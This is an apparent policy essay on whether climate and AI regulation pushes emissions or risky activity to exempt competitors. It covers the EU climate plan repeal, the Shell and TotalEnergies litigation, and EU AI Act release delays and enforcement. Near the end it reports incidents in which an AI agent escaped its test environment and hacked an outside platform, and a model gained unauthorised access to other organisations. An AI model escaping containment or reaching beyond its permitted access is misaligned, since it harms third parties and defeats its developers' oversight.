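In the studies of asset sales, the sellers faced pressure mainly from investors, ratings and bad publicity, and no law required them to have a plan. The reporting rules were legal duties, but they too may have worked largely through investors. The cuts in emission rates at American power plants were larger when the owner belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large listed companies. Jouvenot and Krueger conclude in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* that combined pressure from institutional investors, competitors and other stakeholders probably explains the UK cuts.

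Hastreiter (2024) found that companies pressed by a coalition of investors to act on climate change set more ambitious targets, but found no evidence that they reduced their emissions. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found little evidence that companies made large or immediate cuts after promising to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit.

These results also count against the strongest version of Gözlügöl and Ringe's argument, that companies usually respond to a net-zero promise by selling their dirtiest assets. If they did, their emissions should have fallen soon after the promise. But sales may take longer than the study could observe, and a company that restates its past emissions after a sale would show no fall. Net-zero commitments may well encourage some large emitters to sell assets, but this does not seem to be the typical response.

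A legal duty could lead to more sales than investor pressure does, because a company might outlast a shareholder campaign but cannot wait for a regulator to lose interest. But a law can also bind private buyers whom investors cannot influence. If only the listed company in the refinery example has to follow a plan, the refinery is still worth $20 million more to the private buyer. If the buyer must meet equally strict requirements, the refinery is worth about $80 million to both, and the law no longer gives the company a reason to sell. Investors may still prefer the listed company to sell, so a common duty would not prevent every sale.

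Article 22 would have partly closed this gap because it applied to companies based on their size, whether or not they were listed. But a private European company with 800 employees, or a foreign company with few sales in Europe, could still have bought the refinery and run it without a plan.

### Making a duty survive a sale

The simplest remedy is to extend the duty to private companies, and some governments have begun extending reporting duties this way. Witney notes that some large private companies in the UK have had to report on energy and carbon since 2019. But small and foreign buyers may remain exempt, and those required to write plans may write weak ones.

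Another approach is to stop giving companies credit for emissions they have sold. Suppose the oil company's plan requires a 30% cut, from 10 million tonnes to 7 million. After selling the refinery, it emits 8 million and needs to cut only 1 million more. If the law also required the company to remove the refinery from its starting figure, the target would be 30% below 8 million, or 5.6 million, and the company would still have to cut 2.4 million tonnes from the business it kept. This would end the reward for selling but would not limit the refinery's emissions under its new owner.

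Duchin and colleagues recommend that regulators and rating agencies count pollution by a company's suppliers and business partners. This would include pollution from a sold plant if the seller kept buying from it, as many sellers in their study probably did, but not if the seller stopped dealing with the plant. Companies also find supply-chain emissions harder to measure than their own. Article 22 provided for targets for these emissions where appropriate, so a seller that kept buying the refinery's fuel might have had to count part of the refinery's emissions.

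Gözlügöl and Ringe think a ban on selling carbon-intensive assets would catch too many harmless deals, and it would also stop cleaner operators from taking over badly run plants. They suggest that regulators could vet certain sales against climate goals instead. Disclosure rules could help shareholders challenge a sale, and the sale contract could bind the buyer to standards for running the asset. Gözlügöl and Ringe would consider liability rules if these measures failed. But someone would have to enforce the contract, and a seller that has already met its target may not want to pay for a lawsuit.

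The most direct solution is to attach the duty to the plant, as carbon prices and pollution permits do, so that every owner must meet the same standard. A buyer would pay less for a refinery that needed expensive improvements, but would still have to make them. But a company could move production to an exempt plant, as some American power companies appear to have done. Yang and colleagues therefore favour mandatory reporting without thresholds, although this would also impose costs on very small sites.

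Attaching a duty to the asset would be harder for an AI model than for a refinery. A refinery has one operator at a time, but a developer can sell a copy of a model and keep the original, so the duty would have to follow every copy.

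## The EU climate plan duty: what companies, lawmakers and judges argued

The EU repealed the climate plan duty (Article 22) before any company had to comply with it, so the arguments about its effects were forecasts that were never tested. The record still shows who expected to gain or lose from a common duty, and why. In the same years, Dutch judges heard evidence on whether limiting one oil company's sales would simply shift them to its competitors.

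### The case for a common duty

Campaigners put the level-playing-field argument most directly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Effective Environmental and Climate Protection in the CSDDD*, a 2023 briefing for the EU's negotiators, called for enforceable climate duties so that companies with plans in line with the Paris Agreement "are not disadvantaged compared to" companies without them. It cited a review of the plans of 24 large companies in a net-zero campaign. The review rated 15 of the plans as having low or very low integrity. That finding supports minimum standards for plans, but it doesn't show that the companies wrote weak plans because they feared losing out to rivals.

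Other supporters thought planning would make companies more competitive. Kuzmanova (2023), in *CSDDD*, warned that companies without plans risked falling behind competitors that were better prepared for a low-carbon economy. If so, a company has good reason to plan even if the law doesn't require it. This argument counters the fear that the duty would damage European industry, but it doesn't show that careful firms need protection. Kuzmanova also wanted the directive to cover the whole financial sector, because exempting investors would "tilt the playing field" against the companies they finance.

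When the EU reopened its sustainability rules in 2025, more than 200 companies and investors, including Allianz, Decathlon, H&M and Nestlé, urged it not to weaken them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026). Nineteen German companies asked for reliable regulation and "planning security". A company that has already paid for a climate plan has an interest in keeping the rules, since repeal would spare its slower rivals the same expense.

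Both appeals concerned sustainability rules in general, so some signatories may have cared more about reporting or supply chains than about climate plans. The signatories were also self-selected, so their views don't show what other companies thought. Only a survey of a representative sample, with neutral questions about the plan duty itself, could show how many of the covered companies wanted it.

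### The case against

Opponents asked for a level playing field too. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, summarised a joint business statement in *Building EU due diligence rules that work for all* (2024). The statement complained of inconsistent requirements, administrative burdens and disadvantages for small and medium-sized companies, and asked the European Commission to assess the directive's effect on competitiveness. The summary gave no example of a company that had moved or lost business because of the directive.

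Foreign governments objected as well. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU promised efforts to ensure that its due diligence and reporting laws did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade (quoted in JPX, 2025). Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, had already told the *Financial Times* in December 2024 that his country, one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, would stop selling gas to the EU if strict enforcement cost it 5% of its revenue.

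The size of the possible fines explains why a foreign company might consider withdrawing from the EU. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), the 2024 directive required member states to set the maximum fine at 5% of worldwide turnover or more, while the 2026 amendment set it at 3%. Suppose a foreign company sells €50 billion of goods a year worldwide, including €1.5 billion in the EU. Even at 3%, the maximum fine would equal a full year of its EU sales. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so few companies should expect the maximum. But a company that does little of its business in the EU risks a much larger fine relative to its sales there.

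A threat to withdraw is not evidence of leakage. If Qatar had sent its gas to Asia instead, customers there would have burned it, and European buyers would have looked for other suppliers or used less energy. The effect on total emissions would have depended on what the gas replaced in Asia and what, if anything, replaced it in Europe.

American and Qatari opposition to the law also counts against the simplest leakage argument, that European rules drive business to foreign companies. A foreign government has little reason to oppose a law that burdens only its companies' European rivals, so these governments evidently expected the law to affect their own companies.

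Critics also objected to the turnover test that brought foreign companies within the law's reach. They argued that the EU may interfere with other countries' right to set their own climate policies by regulating emissions along global supply chains. Buser (2024), in *Protecting the climate through EU supply chain legislation*, calls this the "regulatory imperialism" critique. International climate law also expects less of poorer countries than of richer ones. Narrowing the law to European companies would soften this objection but leave more competitors exempt.

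Buser also considers the opposite complaint, that the duty was too weak. National regulators had to check that companies had adopted properly designed plans, but the directive did not require them to supervise how the plans were carried out. A company that carried out its plan could therefore have faced a rival that adopted an acceptable plan and then neglected it.

### From a weaker duty to none

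On 26 February 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the directive to keep the duty to adopt a climate plan but remove the express duty to put the plan into effect. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a negotiating text from June, records that several national governments wanted to keep Article 22 and several others wanted to delete it. Under their compromise, companies would only have had to adopt a plan, and regulators could have advised them on designing it and carrying it out.

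The European Parliament went further, adopting a negotiating position on 13 November 2025 that deleted the plan duty. The vote was 382 to 249, with 13 abstentions, and the centre-right European People's Party voted with the far right to pass it. Members were voting on a large package of amendments, so the result does not measure their views on climate plans alone. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the deletion overnight on 8 to 9 December, and the amending law, Directive (EU) 2026/470, took effect on 18 March 2026.

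In the recital explaining the repeal, the European Union cited the administrative burden on companies and regulators and the risk of legal uncertainty, but did not mention relocation or lost sales. Elsewhere in the preamble, lawmakers quoted a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". But paperwork is mostly a fixed cost, so it should push little business elsewhere. The official reason for the repeal therefore concerns expense and gives little support to the leakage argument.

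Lawmakers did discuss foreign competitors in connection with the EU's separate reporting rules. The Council's June text would have let companies withhold information that could seriously harm their commercial position, but a company could not claim such harm merely because competitors outside the EU did not have to publish the same information. In the final directive, lawmakers cited a "level playing field" to justify extending a reporting exemption for certain European financial holding companies to their foreign counterparts.

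The repeal left companies that choose to have a climate plan with more legal obligations than those that don't. As Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains, a company covered by the reporting rules must disclose its climate plan if it has one. A competitor can avoid publishing targets that campaigners might hold it to by not having a plan, although investors may still reward the company that publishes.

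### Foreign competitors under the same law

The remaining due diligence duties still apply to foreign companies, now with a threshold of €1.5 billion in EU turnover. According to figures from SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups meet the new thresholds. About 480 of the groups, a third, have their headquarters outside the EU. The directive no longer requires any of them to adopt a climate plan, but the figures show that a turnover test can cover hundreds of groups based outside the EU.

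The law would also have covered foreign companies with large sales in Europe, which weakens the argument that it handicaps European companies against foreign ones. A large American manufacturer with such sales would have needed a climate plan, just as its German competitor would.

European companies could still have been at a disadvantage in other markets against rivals that sold too little in Europe to need a plan. Enforcement might also have been uneven, because a European regulator can question managers in Munich more easily than managers in Houston. Opponents could have tested their argument about disadvantage by identifying industries whose main competitors fell below the turnover threshold, which would have been more informative than a general warning about competitiveness.

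"Competitiveness" can also refer to costs in general. A duty that binds every competitor can still lower their profits, so they have good reason to oppose it, and higher costs may discourage investment. But a company can bear these costs without losing anything to competitors, so its complaints about them are not evidence that harm has moved elsewhere.

### Would other suppliers replace Shell's sales?

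In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The environmental group Milieudefensie had argued that Shell owed the Dutch public a duty of care. Although this was a court order rather than a plan duty, it raised the leakage question in an extreme form because it bound Shell but none of its competitors.

The order extended to scope 3 emissions, which for an oil company come mainly from customers burning its fuel. Shell appealed, and in November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order. In *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on a percentage that they could impose on one company. Even in Milieudefensie's own recalculation of the experts' figures, the necessary cut for oil ranged from 28.5% to 51.7%. The lack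 of consensus was enough to dismiss the scope 3 claim, but the judges also considered substitution as a possible additional reason.

Shell argued that it could not control what its customers burned. The judges rejected this, partly because Shell itself had set targets for those emissions. They were more receptive to its argument about supply. About a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced, and two-thirds from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. The district court had let Shell choose how to comply, so it could have complied by reselling less of that fuel.

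Suppose Shell's scope 3 emissions are 90 units, 30 from fuel it produces and 60 from fuel it resells. A 45% cut is 40.5 units, which Shell could achieve by reducing its resale business by about two-thirds, without closing any wells. If other traders then sold the same fuel to the same customers, the leakage rate would be 100%.

Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in a claim. The judges assessed that interest by comparing the situation with and without the order. Economists use the same comparison to define leakage, but they ask how much a rule would probably achieve, while the judges asked whether Shell could comply in a way that did nothing for the people Milieudefensie represented. An order could fail the judges' test even if Shell would in practice have cut some production as well.

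### Enron, tankers and American drilling licences

Shell's economic expert, Richard Druce, relied partly on the 2001 bankruptcy of the energy trader Enron. He found that its effects on the spot market for oil, where traders buy for prompt delivery, lasted only a few months. He inferred that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business and would also take over any business Shell gave up by reselling less.

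Milieudefensie replied that Shell was much harder to replace than Enron. Shell's trading arm owned tankers and storage terminals, lent money to independent producers and helped customers manage risk. The group calculated that Shell earned about $86 per barrel traded, compared with about $1 for Enron. The judges rejected the comparison because the $86 also had to cover Shell's exploration and production costs. They added that Shell's trading arm could keep offering transport and finance even if Shell sold less fuel, so a new seller could buy those services.

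Two climate researchers, Erickson and Green, gave evidence for Milieudefensie. They cited research finding that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of American production lost. Other producers would therefore replace 40% to 80% of the lost fuel, a high leakage rate that still leaves a real reduction.

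The judges accepted that limiting production might reduce emissions, but did not think the American research applied to Shell's sales, because it concerned an entire country and because they considered lost production harder for competitors to replace than lost sales. The distinction makes economic sense, since replacing oil that Shell leaves in the ground requires another company to drill for more, which takes time and money, while another trader can simply buy the already extracted oil that Shell stops reselling. Fuel is also much the same whoever sells it, and economic theory predicts very high leakage under these conditions.

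Milieudefensie also argued that the order would make other oil companies more cautious about new investments. The judges called this too speculative and concluded that Milieudefensie had not established that less resale by Shell would reduce emissions. Their finding concerns what Milieudefensie had proved and is not a measured leakage rate of 100%. Enron was a single case, and it collapsed through bankruptcy, not because of a climate rule.

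The judges also saw that a rise in a company's own emissions figures could be misleading. Greenberg Traurig's *Shell Wins Appeal in Dutch Climate Ruling* (2024) describes their example of Shell selling gas to customers who had previously bought coal from another company. The sale would raise Shell's scope 3 emissions but might lower global emissions. A strict cap on Shell's scope 3 emissions could discourage such sales.

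Article 22 would have left less room than the order against Shell for competitors to take over a company's sales, because it would have covered many large oil companies and traders at once. But traders with little European business could still have taken over sales. A plan that counted a cut in resale as progress would have had the same weakness as the district court's order.

### New oil fields and the French plan duty

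Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Shell (2026) argued in its statement on the hearing that the group's demand was "not effective" and could have serious unintended consequences for Dutch and European competitiveness. The statement did not quantify those consequences. The court is reviewing whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons, so it will not make a new estimate of leakage. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, expect a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

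In May 2026 Milieudefensie also brought a new case that avoids much of the resale problem. The group asks the court to stop Shell from producing oil and gas from fields where it made its final investment decision after 1 January 2022. It also asks the court to ban Shell from selling those fields to other companies, so that Shell could not comply by handing over the wells. Competitors could still increase production elsewhere, so some leakage would remain.

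Shell moved its headquarters from the Netherlands to Britain after the 2021 order, but this is weak evidence that climate rules drive companies away. Shell said it wanted a simpler share structure, and the Dutch courts continued to hear the case against it. Moving a head office also does not relocate oil production. Roessingh and colleagues note that Milieudefensie's view of jurisdiction would let campaigners sue any company in the world in the Netherlands over its contribution to climate change. If Dutch courts accepted that view and could enforce their judgments abroad, fewer of Shell's competitors would be beyond their reach.

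A French court has enforced a duty closer to Article 22. France's duty of vigilance law requires large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies, a French oil company, argued that climate change was too global and had too many causes to fall under that law. On 25 June 2026 the Paris court disagreed and ruled that the company's plan must also address its customers' emissions. It gave TotalEnergies six months to publish a new plan.

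But the court refused to ban new oil and gas projects or order lower production. The judges held that it was not for them to set the company's target, as TotalEnergies (2026) emphasised in its response. The ruling therefore requires no particular cut in sales that competitors could make up. Substitution would become an issue only if the company chose to sell less fuel under its new plan, or if a later court required it to.

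The ruling may also affect what remains of the EU directive. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TotalEnergies found liable for failing to fulfil its climate vigilance obligations*, the claimants say the court considered climate change within the directive's scope even without Article 22. Buser read the 2024 text differently, because lawmakers had rejected a proposal to include climate change in the general due diligence duties. If other courts follow the claimants' reading, some companies may again have to plan for their emissions, and the argument about foreign competitors will return.

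### What stated positions can prove

Lobbying statements are good evidence of what companies want and sometimes of what they believe, but poor evidence of a law's effects. A company that expects higher costs will oppose a duty whether or not its rivals are exempt. One that already has a climate plan may support the duty because it will cost competitors more, even if it never felt pressure to be less careful. Both companies would probably say the same things whether the leakage rate was 5% or 80%.

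A statement is more informative if it goes against the speaker's interests. If a company with high emissions and no plan asked for a strict common duty, it would be harder to explain the request as an attempt to burden rivals. A threat to withdraw is more convincing if the company turns down profitable European contracts. In court, each side can challenge the other's evidence, as Milieudefensie did with the Enron comparison, but each still chooses the experts and examples that suit it.

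Better evidence on the directive's remaining duties may come after July 2029, when companies must start to comply. Researchers could then check whether customers and investment move from covered companies to similar ones just below the thresholds. They could test mandatory climate plans only if a government imposed a duty like Article 22 and kept it in force long enough for companies to respond.

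## AI model releases in the EU: delays, withdrawals and compliance

No company ever had to comply with the EU's climate plan duty, but developers of advanced AI models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. The Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer can postpone its duties by releasing a model there late, or avoid them by never releasing it there. If the leakage argument holds for AI, late or withheld releases should be among the first signs.

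### What the Act and the Code require

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task. Their providers must document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

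The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and completed in July 2025, turns these general duties into detailed commitments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must write a safety framework covering at least four dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also define risk levels, explain which it considers acceptable, and commit to going ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable.

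That last commitment could delay a release, so it might ease the pressure to race. But each developer proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, and a developer with a lenient standard may never have to delay.

Leading developers already followed some of the Code's measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the safety chapter with the safety frameworks and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers collected passages relevant to each measure but did not judge whether the companies complied. Complying with a measure adds little cost for a company that already follows it, and so gives the company little reason to leave Europe. The measure also does little to make that company safer, so most of its benefit has to come from holding less careful rivals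 to the same standard.

### Why releases are the place to look

The Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Act is therefore a market-access rule, and a developer cannot escape it by moving its headquarters.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover below €500 million therefore risks a fine of more than 3% of its turnover. A developer that earned €100 million worldwide, including €2 million in Europe, would risk a fine equal to seven and a half years of its European sales, so it might decide not to sell there.

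A count of late and missing releases shows how often companies delay or withhold models in Europe, but it does not measure leakage, which is how much risk has moved elsewhere. Suppose a developer launches a model in the United States in March and in Europe in June. If it spends those three months on extra safety tests and applies the results everywhere, Europeans wait but users in both places benefit. If it spends them on paperwork, Europeans wait without any safety benefit. If it never launches the model in Europe, it can skip the tests, but this is not leakage if it would have skipped them without the Act.

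### What the GovAI study found

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

The researchers identified 68 cases of delay or non-release. The percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the total appears to count a model twice if it was late in both markets. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine others appeared to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

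Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay.

The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more models from the EU than from the UK. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If they are right, companies can keep a product out of a market because they are unsure how the law applies, even when the law would allow it. A regulator could then prevent some withdrawals by giving clear answers sooner, without relaxing the rules.

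Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. In 2024 it said it would not launch an advanced version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to the German broadcaster DW. Because Meta's rate is far above the average, the 11% figure overstates how often the other three companies held models back.

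Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available. The UK never did, according to the study. The EU waited once, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released there 71 days after the US, while it was the highest-ranked model. European software developers could still build products with it from the same day as Americans.

Delays also became less common over time, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. This could partly be luck. At the study's average pace, the four companies would have released about 20 models in that period. If each had an independent 11% chance of a delay in the EU, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing none. The companies have probably been releasing models faster than that average, which would make luck less likely. The researchers suggest that companies became better at compliance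 and more eager to sell widely, and that regulators made the rules clearer.

### When the US government blocks the release

OpenAI and Anthropic offered some of the most capable models of early 2026, such as GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Most American companies also lacked access to these models, so a European company's lack of access is weak evidence of the effect of European rules.

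The GovAI researchers also report that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. They conclude that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. But the restrictions did not shut European authorities out for long. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

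This complicates any future count, because researchers can no longer assume that a European law or a company's commercial decision explains why a model is available in New York but not in Berlin.

### How far to trust the causes

The GovAI researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Those sources often include the company's own explanation, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was not ready, so the figure of 56 cases may be too high. It could instead be too low, because a company negotiating with a regulator may keep quiet about a legal problem.

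Earlier reports show that different causes of delay are easily confused. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as launches that European law had held up. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had already linked such delays to different laws: the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for Apple; data protection law for Meta; and the AI Act for OpenAI. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply in 2024. OpenAI may have been preparing for them, but a delay then could not show what effect the duties would have once they applied.

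Comparing the EU with the UK provides a partial check, because the UK has similar data protection law but no AI Act. If the Act drives models away, EU releases should have fallen further behind UK releases once the Act's duties began. But the companies delayed no public releases in either market in early 2026, which is some evidence that the duties alone did not keep models out of the EU.

The study provides much less evidence about duties backed by fines, because the rules for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of its eight years and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes that the researchers urged caution. One of them, John Lidiard, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they design AI rules (*Data protection rules slow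 LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

The study's main percentages also combine delays of a few weeks with permanent absences. The two are very different for the leakage argument, because a company that releases a model late in the EU still has to comply with EU rules.

### The survey behind the 60% figure

Critics of the AI Act often cite a much larger number from a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms, in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays. Two lawyers from the firm DLA Piper cite it in an op-ed for the FII Institute, where they compare heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. They do not name the survey's sponsor.

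ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, sponsored the survey and published the European results in *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). The polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned 557 owners and senior managers online between 26 August and 7 September 2025, all at companies with at most 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue. The total of more than 1,000 includes a separate American survey.

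Only the firms that developed AI, about half of the sample (roughly 280 firms), answered the question about delays. Of these, 14% said regulations had "significantly" delayed product development, 45% said regulations had "somewhat" delayed it, and 38% reported no delays.

ACT | The App Association then changed the wording in its executive summary, describing these answers as "launch delays", although a company can fall behind during development and still launch on time. Its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, called them "regulation-driven launch delays". The first news report, Jones (2025), *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, stayed closer to the original wording and described delays in product development.

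In the survey, 60% of all firms also reported slower access to "AI tools" than companies in other regions had, and for most of them the delays were minor. The summary similarly changed this to delayed access to "frontier AI models". One association member quoted there complained about missing Apple features that are not frontier models, such as the ability to control an iPhone from a computer.

The survey and the GovAI study do not contradict each other, because they measured different things:

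| | GovAI study | App Association survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Releases of language models | Small firms that develop AI |
| Whose products | Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Firms with up to 250 employees |
| What counted as a delay | A later release than in the US, or none | Slower product development, in the firm's own opinion |
| Which rules | Any that appeared to be the main cause | Any regulation |
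| Result | 11% in the EU, 7% in the UK | 59% in the EU and UK together |

Counting firms instead of products can produce a large gap by itself. If each product has an independent 11% chance of a delay, a firm with eight products has a 61% chance of at least one. Most small firms have fewer than eight products, so this effect cannot explain the whole difference, but it does mean the two percentages are not comparable.

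The American survey is a better comparison. In it, 44% of developers reported delays due to regulation, although the United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The difference of about 15 percentage points may reflect stricter European rules, differences between the firms, or differences in what managers regard as a delay. European developers most often named approval and compliance procedures, data privacy and security rules, and uncertainty as obstacles. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses had not yet taken effect.

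Other answers fit poorly with the association's conclusion that regulation acts as a "brake". Of all the firms, 61% expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. More developers listed high costs or intellectual property concerns as barriers than listed unclear or restrictive regulation.

The association's estimate of the cost of delays is also too high. For a 12-month delay, the association multiplied a typical firm's annual operating expenses of $1.75 million by several factors, including the 85% of firms that reported savings from AI. The result was $313,000 in lost savings per firm. But the calculation omits the size of the savings, so it treats AI as if it could eliminate a firm's entire operating costs. The median saving in the survey was 8.9%, and including it reduces the estimated loss to about $28,000.

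Another lobby group, CCIA, published similar results in 2026. In its survey, 58% of founders had delayed entering another EU market and 45% had paused or cancelled features. Such delays are a real problem for start-ups, but one that puts off expanding from Germany to Spain is still doing business under EU law.

OpenEvidence, an American medical AI service that withdrew from the EU and the UK, is a better example for critics. According to the op-ed, the company cited regulatory risk. The AI Act cannot fully explain the withdrawal, because it does not apply in the UK. Medical products also face separate rules, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about the effects of requiring a safety framework.

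### Who signed the Code

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google, but it can propose its own way of meeting them.

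Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted detailed commitments rather than leave a large market, as the theory of market-access rules predicts. Their signatures are weaker evidence for the level-playing-field argument, because a company might sign either because it wants its rivals to be careful too or because signing is the easiest way to satisfy the regulator. If Meta's own method turned out to be less demanding, the signatories would bear costs that Meta, a direct competitor, did not, unless the AI Office noticed and objected.

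### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models or have others test them, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Cornelißen notes that companies risk fines for breaking the main rules, and also for giving false or incomplete answers or refusing access. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

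The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team this small has to choose its targets, so a developer's chance of being inspected may depend on how prominent it is.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Two days later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left some providers out of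 the security requests because it was already in close contact with them.

The EU AI Office made formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. The requests became public in October, after security incidents during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts about models that escape from a company's internal tests.

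On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also threatened stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would leave Europeans without a model, as a voluntary withdrawal would, but the company would be trying to stay in the market.

Fines may take much longer. The procedural rules for imposing them were still in draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer deciding whether to launch a model next month may care more about a possible order to withdraw it than about a fine several years away.

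The GovAI data end in May 2026, so they cannot show whether companies have kept models out of Europe since enforcement began. An updated count would need to separate the AI Act's effect from the effects of data protection law, American export controls and developers' decisions to restrict dangerous models everywhere.

### Missing summaries and Chinese developers

Outsiders can easily check whether a model has the required public summary of its training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a count by researchers in Dublin, found 39 summaries in the first week of August 2026. The researchers thought about 20 other models should have had one, not counting models that have until 2027 to comply. These numbers do not give a simple compliance rate, because some companies publish one summary for a whole family of models.

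Many of the published summaries contained little useful information. Of the 38 the researchers graded, most received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider listed the websites it had collected data from, as called for in the official template. Some documents were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, though the researchers acknowledge that Sol might not need its own summary if it is based on Luna.

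Paperwork as cheap as this neither drives companies out of Europe nor restrains careless ones.

The researchers found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models. Chinese developers can compete with American ones. The researchers cite reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparable in ability to the larger American models.

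Some Chinese developers may have left the document unpublished because they believe they do not offer their models in the EU in the legal sense, and others because they doubt that the Commission will pursue them. Cost is an unlikely reason, since other companies produced the document with little effort.

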